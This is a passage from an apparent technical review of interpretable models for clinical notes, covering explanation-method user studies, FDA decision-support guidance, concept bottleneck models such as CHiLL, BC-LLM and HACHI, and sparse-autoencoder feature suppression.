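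*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) measured how often different explanation methods select the same words in film reviews. The top 10% of tokens chosen by LIME and by integrated gradients overlapped by 16%, compared with 10% for random choices. Two hospitals using the same encoder but different explanation methods could therefore show their staff mostly different evidence for the same prediction. A linear model's word contributions vary much less, since the only real choice is whether to measure them from zero or from an average patient.

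### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability is a stricter test than recognition because people must apply what they learned to new cases. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested it with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one version, students saw 16 examples with the model's predictions and then guessed its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and guessed again. In the other version, students saw an input with the model's prediction and guessed what the model would predict for an edited copy. In both versions, half of the model's predictions were wrong, so students could not succeed just by giving the right answer.

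In the text task, a recurrent network classified sentences from film reviews. Students guessed correctly 62.7% of the time before they saw any explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, and the best of the five methods, a combination of the other four, raised it by 3.8 points. None of the changes was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals extended about 10 points or more in each direction, so a useful benefit remains possible.

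LIME did help on a second task with tabular data, where the model predicted people's income from a few personal details. Accuracy rose by 11.3 points (confidence interval ±8.8). This was the only significant result among ten combinations of method and task, and the chance that at least one of the ten would look this strong by luck is roughly one in eight. The result is still plausible, because weights should be easier to remember for a dozen or so fixed features than for words that change with every text.

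In one failure with text, a model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and students had to guess its output after three words were changed. LIME gave each of the five words it selected a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, so none of the changes seemed to matter. But the prediction flipped to negative. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher student ratings of the explanations went with more correct guesses, so the ratings didn't reveal such failures.

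Sixteen examples may be too few to learn from, and some students reported struggling to remember what they had learned. Pruthi and colleagues replaced the human students with neural networks, which can be trained on many more examples. A network trained to imitate people's judgements of 600 film reviews was right 75.5% of the time without explanations and up to 81.5% when it was also given the passages those people had highlighted. Of the explanations computed from a model, attention and integrated gradients helped such networks most, and LIME was among the least helpful. Highlights can therefore carry usable information, but a busy clinician would find it harder than a network to learn from hundreds of them.

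### Changing the model's output

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) compared explanations of a word-count model with explanations of BERT in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. Both models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The word-count model, a logistic regression on TF-IDF values of single words, was correct 87.8% of the time, and BERT was correct 89.8% of the time. People are correct only about 60% of the time on this task, so participants had little prior knowledge to confuse with what the model had learned.

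The researchers recruited 173 crowd workers in the United States and gave each 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews over 90 minutes. For each review, participants first guessed the model's prediction. They then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident, without changing what the review said about the stay. During training, they saw highlighted words and watched the prediction change as they typed. In the test, they still saw the prediction but no highlights. A test review followed every two training reviews, which reduced the memory problem that Hase and Bansal had encountered.

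One group working with BERT saw the coefficients of a linear "student", a bag-of-words model the researchers had trained to copy BERT's answers on 13,700 other reviews. The student agreed with BERT 88.2% of the time. Another group saw the same coefficients and a fixed list of the student's 20 strongest words for each class.

| Model | Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence (test) | Predictions flipped (test) |
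|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 53.1% | 5.9 points | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | Coefficients | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT | Linear student's coefficients | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT | Linear student's coefficients and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

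No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, even for the linear model. This is a serious problem for the claim that people can simulate linear models over words. The task required adding up dozens of weights that participants had seen only in passing. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with models of house prices, in which participants could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

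Editing requires less knowledge, since a participant only has to know a few words that push the prediction one way. When participants could see linear coefficients, their edits lowered the model's confidence by 21.3 points, compared with 8.0 points without them. In the test, when the coefficients were hidden, the benefit shrank to 2.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 6.0). Arora and colleagues describe this as statistically significant, but the interval just includes zero, so it is fairly weak evidence that people remembered anything useful.

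The word list for BERT had a much clearer effect. It increased the fall in confidence by 14.3 points (8.7 to 19.9) and the share of flipped predictions by 18.7 percentage points (10.8 to 26.6). About one in five edits used a word from the list, even in the test. Integrated gradients helped only during training, and LIME didn't help at all.

These results favour a short global list over highlights in single texts, but they don't show that people understand linear models better than encoders. Nobody working with the logistic regression saw a list of its strongest words, and such a list might have helped just as much. A hospital with an encoder could train a linear student model on the encoder's predictions and show its staff the student's word list. Rudin's objection would still apply, because if the student has 88% agreement with the encoder, its prediction differs from the encoder's in about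 one case in eight.

It is unclear how much of this applies to clinicians. Doctors know what "metastatic" means for a patient, so they would start with better guesses about a clinical model than crowd workers had about fake reviews. The same knowledge could mislead them when the model has learned something odd, such as a lower risk for patients with asthma. The editing task resembles an audit in which someone tests whether a suspicious word changes the score, so a global word list should help there too. But neither task measures whether explanations help doctors treat patients better or notice wrong predictions.

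### Clinicians and wrong advice

Few experiments have directly tested how clinicians respond to highlighted words in notes, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of explanation. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed doses of two drugs for 16 patient cases. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses that other doctors had chosen, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a simple list of important features. The AI suggestions significantly changed what doctors prescribed, but adding the explanation did not increase their influence. Doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were also did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced them. Surveying hospital staff about whether they like an explanation may therefore be a poor way to measure its effect.

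Doctors should follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, so more influence would not necessarily have been good. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, describes one experiment that deliberately varied whether the advice given to clinicians was correct. Explanations improved performance across cases with correct and incorrect advice combined. But the review found over-reliance or similar biases in some studies, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or clinicians were short of time. Another review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, reports that badly used explanations can lead to too much trust or too little.

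Studies of other decisions give further reason for caution. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, people choosing between job candidates did worse after wrong advice, and explanations didn't prevent this. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians who chose whether to give a treatment struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted an AI's suggestions.

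One plausible reason is the effort of checking. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were simpler than the task, but not when they were equally complex. If this applies to clinical text, highlights would add little to a 19-word triage note, which a nurse can read in seconds. They could help more with a 2,000-word discharge summary if they quickly led the doctor to a passage they could check. A table of 300 small contributions would probably take as long to assess as the summary.

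Medical coding has the advantage that a coder can immediately check a predicted code against the note. Kim and Deng (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, nevertheless concluded that their automatic coding system still needed professional coders. It predicted codes more accurately than human coders did, but the available explanation methods were not good enough at identifying the text that supported each code.

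### What US device rules ask for

Whether a clinician can check a recommendation also matters legally. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software for clinicians that meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on 29 January, gives FDA's current interpretation of the law. Software that fails any of the criteria counts as a device and may need FDA review before it goes on sale.

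To meet the first three criteria, software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a clinician's judgement rather than replace it. Discharge summaries and written radiology reports count as medical information, so a model that uses only notes can meet the first two. The fourth criterion requires the software to let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

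No explanation can satisfy that criterion if the decision is urgent, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. The FDA gives the example of software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. The agency also treats software as a device if it uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide immediate escalation of care. An analysis in the National Law Review notes that "time-critical" could cover many health care settings. A readmission score that a doctor reviews before discharge may be more likely to meet the criterion, but the FDA's examples of devices include software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements.

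For less urgent decisions, the FDA recommends that developers identify the model's inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and report how well it performed. They should also describe the data they used, so that clinicians can judge whether it represents their patients. The FDA also recommends that the software show relevant information about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected inputs. Software that uses an encoder would presumably warn clinicians when it had cut off part of a long note, and software that uses a bag-of-words model could list the words in the note that are missing from its vocabulary.

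One of the FDA's examples resembles a model that uses clinical notes. The software uses a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, to suggest follow-up options. It fails the fourth criterion partly because clinicians can't see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". They also don't get a clear description of which information it takes from the record, or enough detail about the data used to develop and test it.

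A bag-of-words model can supply the key variables exactly, as a short list of the words that contributed most to this patient's score. Printing all 30,000 coefficients would not help, since the guidance warns against information overload and asks developers to show the most relevant information first. An encoder's 768 numbers would not work as key variables because clinicians need inputs they understand, but word attributions could be shown instead. The FDA accepts machine learning of any complexity as a basis for recommendations, and it does not require a test of whether the displayed variables are the ones the model used. An unfaithful list could therefore look adequate to a reviewer while showing clinicians the wrong basis for the recommendation.

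Either kind of list would cover only part of what the FDA recommends. A doctor who sees "hospice" highlighted can read the sentence it came from and judge whether it supports a high predicted risk of death. To decide whether to rely on the score for this patient, the doctor also needs to know which hospitals the training notes came from and how often the model was wrong on similar patients.

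## Linear models over features that a language model extracts

A clinician who sees that "effusion" raised a patient's score still doesn't know whether the note reported an effusion or ruled one out. A linear model can avoid this problem by using answers to clinical questions instead of word counts. A language model reads the note and answers, for example, "Does this patient have a pleural effusion?", and logistic regression gives each answer a weight. Researchers call this a concept bottleneck model because the prediction can use only the answers. Such a model can have a dozen weights instead of 30,000, each for a question that a doctor might ask. Its weakness is that the language model is much harder to inspect than a word count.

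### From a question to a weight

McInerney and colleagues' system, CHiLL, starts with a list of questions. The team used twelve questions to predict readmission and death in hospital. Ten were about the most common diagnosis codes in the training data, and the other two were about whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. For the chest X-ray reports, the team's radiologist wrote questions such as "Does this patient have a normal cardiac silhouette?", which gave 105 features.

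The software splits each note into pieces of up to 512 tokens, uses at most four of them, and gives each piece to Flan-T5 together with a question. Flan-T5 is an open language model from Google that runs on a single graphics processor, so a hospital doesn't have to send its notes to an outside company. The software then takes the probabilities that Flan-T5 assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word and computes

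$$x = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "no" has 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the value is 0.6. The patient's final value for the question is the highest from any piece. Logistic regression then learns one coefficient per question. Only the regression needs training, and it uses only the outcomes, so nobody has to label notes with the right answers.

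Without the averaging that Huang and colleagues added for ClinicalBERT, long notes have more chances to produce a false "yes". If Flan-T5 wrongly favoured "yes" for 5% of pieces, and the errors were independent, a note with four pieces would get a false "yes" about 19% of the time.

The table gives AUROCs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Features | Readmission | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
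| 100 words (TF-IDF) | 0.613 ± 0.020 | 0.787 ± 0.031 |
| Twelve questions, probabilities | 0.626 ± 0.020 | 0.806 ± 0.029 |
| Twelve questions, yes or no | 0.603 ± 0.020 | 0.719 ± 0.033 |
| Ten diagnosis questions, probabilities | 0.614 ± 0.020 | 0.752 ± 0.032 |
| Ten diagnosis questions, yes or no | 0.589 ± 0.020 | 0.699 ± 0.035 |
| The ten actual diagnosis codes | 0.645 ± 0.019 | 0.697 ± 0.037 |
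| Flan-T5 asked for the outcome directly | 0.579 ± 0.020 | 0.816 ± 0.030 |

The twelve questions did slightly better than the 100 words, but the intervals overlap too much to give good evidence of a real difference. The X-ray results were just as close, at 0.889 for the questions and 0.881 for 100 words. At this level of accuracy, the advantage of the questions is a shorter and clearer list. A larger model using 1,000 words did better than the questions, by 0.042 on readmission and 0.057 on death.

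More questions would probably help. When McInerney and colleagues removed X-ray questions at random, the results suggested that accuracy had not levelled off at 105 questions. The radiologist also noticed useful findings that no question covered. Newer models would probably answer more accurately than Flan-T5, which dates from 2022.

Kashyap (2025), in *Applying Language Models to Patient Health Records*, had GPT-4 extract 254 signs of dementia from the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* and look for each one in MIMIC-III notes. A linear model over the results identified the type of dementia with an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for a logistic regression over words and phrases and 0.48 for GPT-4 asked directly. The same approach did less well on liver disorders, where it beat the word-and-phrase model on only two of four labels and beat GPT-4 on only one.

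### A radiologist reads the weights

The radiologist who wrote the X-ray questions also marked which of them should matter for each of the 12 labels. For each label, McInerney and colleagues ranked the questions by coefficient and used AUROC to measure how well the ranking placed the marked questions above the rest. The mean AUROC was 0.67. It was 1.00 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the central part of the chest), which had only one marked question, and 0.29 for lung opacity. For five of the 12 labels, the question with the largest coefficient was marked. The agreement is only moderate, but the radiologist's marks were not exhaustive, and some unmarked questions with large coefficients may also have been relevant.

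For atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, the radiologist also judged the main weights after training and found that most matched clinical expectations. An exception was "apical lucency", a dark area at the top of the lung on the image. It suggests air around the lung, which can cause atelectasis, but the model gave it a negative weight. McInerney and colleagues suspect this is because air around the lung is so urgent that a radiologist who finds it may not mention the atelectasis. If so, the negative weight helps predict whether a report mentions atelectasis but is misleading about whether the patient has it.

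Splitting the prediction into two steps also helps people locate errors. In one report of pneumonia, Flan-T5 correctly identified consolidation, a classic sign of the disease, but the linear model gave it a negative weight. The prediction was still right because other features outweighed the mistake, and a clinician could trace the error to the weight. In the disputed edema case, the error was in the reference label.

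### Letting a language model propose the questions

CHiLL requires someone who knows which questions to ask. BC-LLM, introduced in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024), instead has a language model propose the questions and uses patient data to decide which ones to keep. The language model first lists key phrases for each note, such as "chronic kidney disease". A bag-of-words model over these phrases finds the ones that best predict the outcome, and the language model turns them into a small starting set of yes-or-no questions.

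BC-LLM then revises the set one question at a time. It drops a question, picks a random half of the patients and fits the phrase model again to find out what the remaining questions miss. The language model uses the top phrases to propose about ten replacements and answers each of them for every note. In the simplest version, which considers one replacement at a time, the other half of the patients determines the probability of accepting it:

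$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(\text{held-out outcomes} \mid \text{new set})}{P(\text{held-out outcomes} \mid \text{old set})}\right)$$

Both probabilities come from models fitted to the first half. BC-LLM always accepts a replacement that predicts the held-out patients better, and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid settling too early on one set of questions. If the new question makes each of 500 held-out outcomes just 1% less probable, the ratio is $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$, and BC-LLM will almost certainly reject it. Testing on held-out data protects against suggestions that sound medically sensible but don't predict anything in these patients.

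Feng and colleagues tried BC-LLM at a hospital that already had a readmission model for heart-failure patients. The existing model used laboratory values and bedside measurements and had an AUROC of 0.60. BC-LLM used the existing model's risk score as one input and added four questions about the discharge summary. With 1,000 patients for training and 500 for testing, it reached an AUROC of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.70). A bag-of-words model reached 0.52 (0.46 to 0.58), which is close to chance.

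The improvement of 0.04 over the hospital's model is small compared with the width of the interval. The larger lead over word counts probably reflects the small training set, since word models did much better on readmission in MIMIC with more patients. The lead still shows a strength of concept features, because a language model already connects "heroin" with "drug use", whereas a word model has to learn a separate weight for each term from the outcomes.

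Four clinicians rated how relevant each feature was to readmission, from 1 to 3, without knowing which method had produced it. The BC-LLM questions averaged 2.5, and the features from every other method averaged 2.1 or less. These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The clinicians also liked that some questions pointed to possible actions, such as scheduling follow-up appointments, although the weight on the question about appointments is not a causal effect.

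BC-LLM's final prediction is an average over several saved sets of questions. How often a question appears in these sets is a useful indication of uncertainty. For example, "history of drug use" appeared in 76% of them and "substance dependence" in only 6%. Averaging also makes the model less simple than "four questions" suggests, because the sets included about ten different questions and an average of several logistic regressions has no single table of weights.

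Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the search will find the best set of questions even if many of the language model's suggestions are poor. The proof assumes that there is a single best set and that the language model proposes the right questions often enough. Real data may have no single best set. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) constructed an artificial dataset that seven different combinations of concepts could explain. They suggest offering experts several alternatives, because the most predictive concepts may not make sense to a person.

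Searching also takes a lot of computation, since the language model has to reread the notes for every revision. Five passes through 1,000 patients with four questions each require about 20,000 readings. *ClinStructor* (2025) avoids this by extracting all the features in a single step, but it therefore doesn't adjust them based on what the first model missed.

### What clinicians caught by reading five questions

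Several of the same researchers later added clinicians to the search. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) used a system called HACHI to predict which children with a head injury had a traumatic brain injury. Each model had five questions. After each round, a team that included an emergency clinician spent one to two hours reviewing the results, then changed the data or the instructions.

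| Round | AUROC | What the team noticed | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | Questions about a "brain bleed" and about whether the note mentions the Glasgow Coma Scale | Removed children with earlier scan results; allowed only questions about the patient |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Required each weight to have the expected sign |
| 3 | 0.90 | AUROC of 0.93 at one campus and 0.71 at the other | Gave the two campuses equal weight |
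| 4 | 0.91 | AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.80 at the two campuses | |

The "brain bleed" question is a case of label leakage, in which an input reveals the outcome. Doctors usually learn of a bleed from a CT scan, and the model was supposed to help them decide whether to order one. The team found that many of the children had come from another emergency department that had already diagnosed the bleed. People reading word lists have caught similar leaks, such as the researchers' identification numbers in the lupus notes, but this model had only five items to read.

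Requiring each weight to have the expected sign is more questionable. The language model supplied the expected direction for each question, and HACHI rejected questions whose weights disagreed, so the model was bound to look sensible. In the pneumonia example, this rule would have kept "asthma" out of the model without alerting anyone to the reason for its negative weight. The odd weight on a normal coma score may also have had an explanation, since a note that records a normal score has to mention the scale, and in the first round merely mentioning the scale had raised the predicted risk.

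The final model compared well with the alternatives. PECARN, an established rule for deciding which children to scan, had an AUROC of 0.75 on the same notes, although its designers aimed to miss as few injuries as possible. A model that used an unrefined list of risk factors reached 0.88. Much of the accuracy therefore came from starting with reasonable questions.

In a second project, on kidney injury after surgery, the clinicians noticed that the first ten questions were all about the patient. Adding questions about the operation raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70. The team then made the definitions more precise, for instance by counting an expected blood loss of over 500 mL as a sign of major surgery, and the AUROC rose to 0.73. On patients from a later period, the three models had AUROCs of 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76, so the more precise definitions did not improve the AUROC there. Their main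 benefit may be that different clinicians are more likely to answer a question the same way.

### The opaque step

All these models compute the score exactly from the answers, but the answers come from a language model that is larger than BERT and no easier to explain. McInerney and colleagues accept that people can't easily verify whether a value reflects the question. In their X-ray results, the question with the largest weight for an enlarged cardiomediastinum was almost identical to the label, yet the model's AUROC was 0.764, the lowest of the 12. Either Flan-T5 often misread the reports, or its answers followed a different definition from the one used by the program that assigned the labels. A clinician who looked only at the weights would have no reason to suspect either problem.

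The CHiLL paper mainly responds by favoring questions whose answers someone can check against the note. A clinician can look for an enlarged heart in a report, but any answer to "Is the patient at risk of death?" is itself a prediction. Checking takes time, and the paper warns that clinicians may accept answers too hastily. It also says that CHiLL is not ready for use with patients.

HACHI makes checking easier with a web page that displays the language model's answer for every note. The final head-injury model includes a question about "head trauma", although every child was there for a suspected head injury. The answers showed that in about 5% of cases nobody had seen an injury happen and there was no reliable history. Feng and colleagues also point out that clinicians could answer the five questions at the bedside. This would remove the language model from daily use, but the weights would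 still come from its answers, and a clinician might answer differently.

Other designs gain accuracy by loosening the connection between the concepts and the prediction. *SHIFAMIND* (Sved and Lu, 2026) assigns 50 common diagnosis codes to MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. It had an average F1 of 0.712, compared with 0.164 for a strict concept bottleneck model with 160 concepts. But the concept scores it displays come from a separate part of the network and are not used in the diagnosis. The diagnosis instead uses 768 numbers that attention assembles from the whole note, which are as hard to interpret as any other dense representation. When Sved and Lu removed the attention to individual concepts, the F1 fell only to 0.689. They caution against treating the model's internal concepts as validated detectors of what their names suggest, and they have not yet tested the explanations with clinicians.

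The strict model also scored lower than expected. Its concepts included "gout", "asthma" and "insulin", and the codes included gout, asthma and long-term insulin use, so simple keyword matching should have done well on those codes. The low score may come from how the model learned its concepts rather than from the bottleneck itself.

### Questions that restate the outcome

In CHiLL, adding questions about chronic illness and life-threatening conditions raised the AUROC for death in hospital from 0.752 to 0.806. Most of that gain probably came from "Is the condition life-threatening?", which is close to asking whether the patient will die. Flan-T5 reached 0.816 when prompted to predict the outcome directly, without training on these patients. A doctor learns very little from being told that the predicted risk is high mainly because the patient has a life-threatening condition. McInerney and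 colleagues recommend questions that correlate with the outcome but are distinct from it. Following this advice can reduce accuracy, because a question that nearly repeats the outcome is often the best predictor.

The overlap is even clearer in a model for acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, built it to identify past cases among 1,953 MIMIC-IV patients. Llama-3 answered yes-or-no questions about the patients' discharge summaries and other reports, and a neural network combined the answers with concepts based on measurements. The answers improved performance by 8–10%, but one of the questions was whether the patient had ARDS.

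Narain and colleagues argue that the notes carry less risk of leakage because clinicians wrote them independently of the labelling, but the expert who assigned the labels had read the same kinds of notes. Copying a conclusion from a discharge summary is a reasonable way to fill in missing diagnoses in old records, but as an explanation, "the notes suggest ARDS" adds almost nothing to the prediction.

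Even so, a visible concept is easy to correct. In one patient, a false "yes" to the ARDS question caused a false alarm, and changing it to "no" fixed the prediction. Narain and colleagues made such changes systematically for misclassified patients. Setting several concepts to their true values recovered 18 of 22 missed cases, but setting them to their average values recovered 17. A corrected prediction is therefore weak evidence that someone has found the original mistake. They edited concepts only for patients whose predictions were wrong, so the experiment does not show how many correct predictions the same edits would have spoiled.

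### Extra information in soft answers

Leakage can occur even when the question itself is harmless. Feng and colleagues give the example of identifying birds with the question "does this bird have a gray breast". A person would answer 0 for a bird without one. A model that gives soft values (any number between 0 and 1) might output 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a gray head. The final classifier can use that 0.2 to identify the species, even though the value reflects something other than a gray breast. The risk is greatest when the answers and the final prediction are trained together, because training can then make the answers encode the label.

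CHiLL avoids joint training because it never adjusts Flan-T5 to the outcomes, but Flan-T5's probabilities still seem to contain information beyond the answers to its questions. For death in hospital, a linear model using yes-or-no answers to the ten diagnosis questions had an AUROC of 0.699, almost the same as the 0.697 for the actual diagnosis codes. With probabilities, the AUROC rose to 0.752. Estimates of ten diagnoses would not normally predict death better than the diagnoses themselves. Errors in the billing codes could explain part of the gap, and McInerney and colleagues say that the probabilities express uncertainty. Flan-T5 may also give higher probabilities when a note describes a sicker patient, in which case a value of 0.6 for "hypertension" would partly measure how sick the patient is.

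BC-LLM limits the problem by having the language model output 0 or 1, with a probability allowed only when the answer is unclear. It also keeps feature extraction separate from training on outcomes. Strict yes-or-no answers are easier to interpret, but in CHiLL they lowered the AUROC of the twelve-question model by 0.023 for readmission and by almost 0.09 for death.

### Overlapping questions

Concepts can overlap just as words do. The first kidney-injury model from HACHI had a weight of 0.53 on "renal impairment" and −0.36 on "no kidney disease". If a patient changes from the second description to the first, their score rises by 0.89, more than either weight alone. The next model had a weight of 1.03 on exploratory laparotomy, a major abdominal operation, and 0.40 on high-risk surgery. A patient having that operation would probably count as "yes" for both, which would add 1.43 to their score.

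The weights also depend on the other questions in the model and on the choice of patients. Over the four rounds of the head-injury project, the weight on loss of consciousness went from 2.70 to 3.46, 4.34 and finally 1.58. A "yes" multiplied the odds by about 77 in the third round but only about 5 in the fourth. The question was the same, but the fourth model combined it with different questions and gave the two campuses equal influence.

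BC-LLM instructs the language model not to propose a question whose answers would match or contradict those to an existing question more than 95% of the time. This rules out asking about both "high blood pressure" and "hypertension", but related conditions seldom match that closely, so suppressors can still occur. Suppressors are easier to deal with in a short list of questions, because a hospital could print the covariance pattern next to each of a dozen weights, and its doctors could plausibly draw the diagram of causes that Martin and Haufe's method requires.

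## Breaking an encoder's representation into named features

A concept feature exists only if a person or a language model thought of the question behind it, and the radiologist in the CHiLL study noticed useful findings that no question covered. A sparse autoencoder learns features without anyone choosing them in advance. It is a small network that rewrites an encoder's dense vector as a few active features out of thousands. People or language models then work out what each feature means, though a feature may have no clear meaning.

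### From a dense vector to a few active features

The autoencoder takes one token's vector $h$, which has 768 numbers in a BERT-sized encoder. It computes a score for each candidate feature, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It then tries to rebuild the original vector from the features it kept:

$$z = \text{TopK}_k(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

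Each feature $j$ has its own direction $d_j$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and its activation $z_j$ sets how much of that direction goes into $\hat h$. Training adjusts the weights over millions of tokens to make $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) applies a method called CAST to hospital discharge notes, using 8,192 features, of which 64 are active per token. Some autoencoders use a lasso penalty on $z$ instead of a fixed limit on the number of active features.

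The list of features is longer than the vector because an encoder may store more features than its vector has numbers. It can do this by giving features overlapping directions, provided only a few features occur at once. Suppose the vector has two numbers, only one feature can be active at a time, and the three features are "walks unaided" with direction (1, 0), "needs oxygen" with (0, 1) and "line break" with (0.6, 0.8). Each feature's score is the dot product of the vector and that feature's direction.

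| Dense vector | Scores | Feature kept | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2, 0, 1.2 | walks unaided | (2, 0) |
| (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | line break | (3, 4) |
| (2, 2) | 2, 2, 2.8 | line break | (1.68, 2.24) |

The reconstruction is perfect for the first two tokens. The third token's vector combines "walks unaided" and "needs oxygen" equally, but the autoencoder represents it with the line-break feature. The squared error is still just 2% of the vector's squared length, so a close reconstruction doesn't prove that the features are right.

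Rotating the encoder's 768 output numbers changes all of them without changing any prediction. Sparse features avoid this problem because the autoencoder could rotate its directions to match, and the same features would be active.

In the last step, Mu and Chen named each feature by giving a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the ten passages that activated the feature most strongly and prompting it for a description of one or two sentences.

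### A vocabulary of learned features

The result resembles a bag of words, since each token or text becomes a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) replaced words with sparse features in a standard search formula that, like TF-IDF, gives less weight to common terms. Each search scored 1 if the right web passage ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on. The average score was 0.183 with words, 0.368 with sparse features and 0.411 with the original dense vectors. Features help partly because "cat" and "kitty" can activate the same one. A feature can also activate differently for "fever" in "denies fever" than in "has fever", because the encoder has already taken the context into account.

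A feature is harder to check than a word count, which anyone can check by searching the note. Checking a feature requires running the encoder and the autoencoder, and the feature's name is a guess based on a few examples.

The list of active features is also much less sparse for a whole note than for one token. Mu and Chen's discharge notes have about 5,000 tokens each, and each token has 64 active features. When they summed each feature over a note, so many totals were non-zero in some versions that recording which features were present was no longer useful. Even a note with 5,000 different words would use only a sixth of a 30,000-word vocabulary.

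### Hidden meanings in "and"

Before CAST, *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to explain a medical coding model trained on MIMIC-III. The model's attention sometimes highlighted irrelevant words, such as "and" for the postoperative wound infection code. Decomposing the vector of that "and" revealed an active feature about wounds failing to heal. This fits Edin and colleagues' suggestion that encoders store information about nearby words in the vectors of uninformative tokens.

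Wu and colleagues tested this on other common words that attention had highlighted. The active features indicated the right code in 91% of cases, compared with 61% when the team treated each number in the encoder's representation as a feature and 37% for random features. The team had used the same test notes to link features to codes, which probably raised all three figures.

They also subtracted individual features from the highlighted tokens. If a feature explains a prediction well, subtracting it should lower the probability of the predicted code and leave the probabilities of other codes unchanged. The ratio of the change in the predicted code's probability to the change in the others was 0.326, barely better than the 0.316 from removing the highlighted tokens entirely.

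### Subtracting documentation artefacts

Mu and Chen wanted to change the model as well as explain it. They predicted which patients would die within 30 days of leaving hospital, using 49,832 MIMIC-IV discharge notes with about 1,830 deaths. They left out patients who died in hospital or went to a hospice. They were concerned that an encoder might learn from templates, separators and other documentation artefacts that carry no information about the patient's condition.

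Mu and Chen first trained autoencoders on 200,000 MIMIC notes. They then used Gemini to classify each feature by whether it was an artefact of formatting or de-identification, and whether it was related to mortality. They ran this step three times and suppressed a feature only if it was classified as an artefact unrelated to mortality in every run. Only about half of the features classified as artefacts in at least one run met this standard.

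During fine-tuning, CAST subtracts the suppressed features from each token's vector and passes the result to the encoder's remaining layers:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t - \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{artefacts}} z_{t,j}\, d_j$$

Everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in the vector. But if the autoencoder has encoded clinical information in an artefact feature, subtracting that feature removes the information too. In the toy example, suppressing "line break" would change the third token's vector from (2, 2) to (0.32, −0.24), removing nearly all its information about walking and oxygen.

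The suppressed features include line breaks, semicolons, tick-box notation and the placeholders that replaced names and dates. The placeholders in Mu and Chen's examples are in the MIMIC-III format, but MIMIC-IV replaces identifiers with three underscores, so suppressing the placeholder features probably makes little difference to predictions from MIMIC-IV notes.

### How much CAST improves prediction

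Mu and Chen tested CAST on Clinical BERT (they write "ClinicalBERT", but it is not Huang's model) and on Clinical Longformer. The table gives AUROCs for the TopK version of the autoencoder, inserted at two layers.

| Encoder and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from the text | CAST | Linear classifier on sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical BERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.827 |
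| Clinical BERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.797 |
| Clinical Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.815 |
| Clinical Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.778 |

CAST's largest gain over ordinary fine-tuning is 0.026, for Clinical BERT at layer 11. Deleting the artefacts from the text achieved almost all of that gain, but didn't help in the other three cases. For Longformer, CAST's gain is 0.007 at layer 11 and there is none at layer 8. A hospital would have gained more by switching from Clinical BERT to an ordinary fine-tuned Longformer, which reads more of the note at once.

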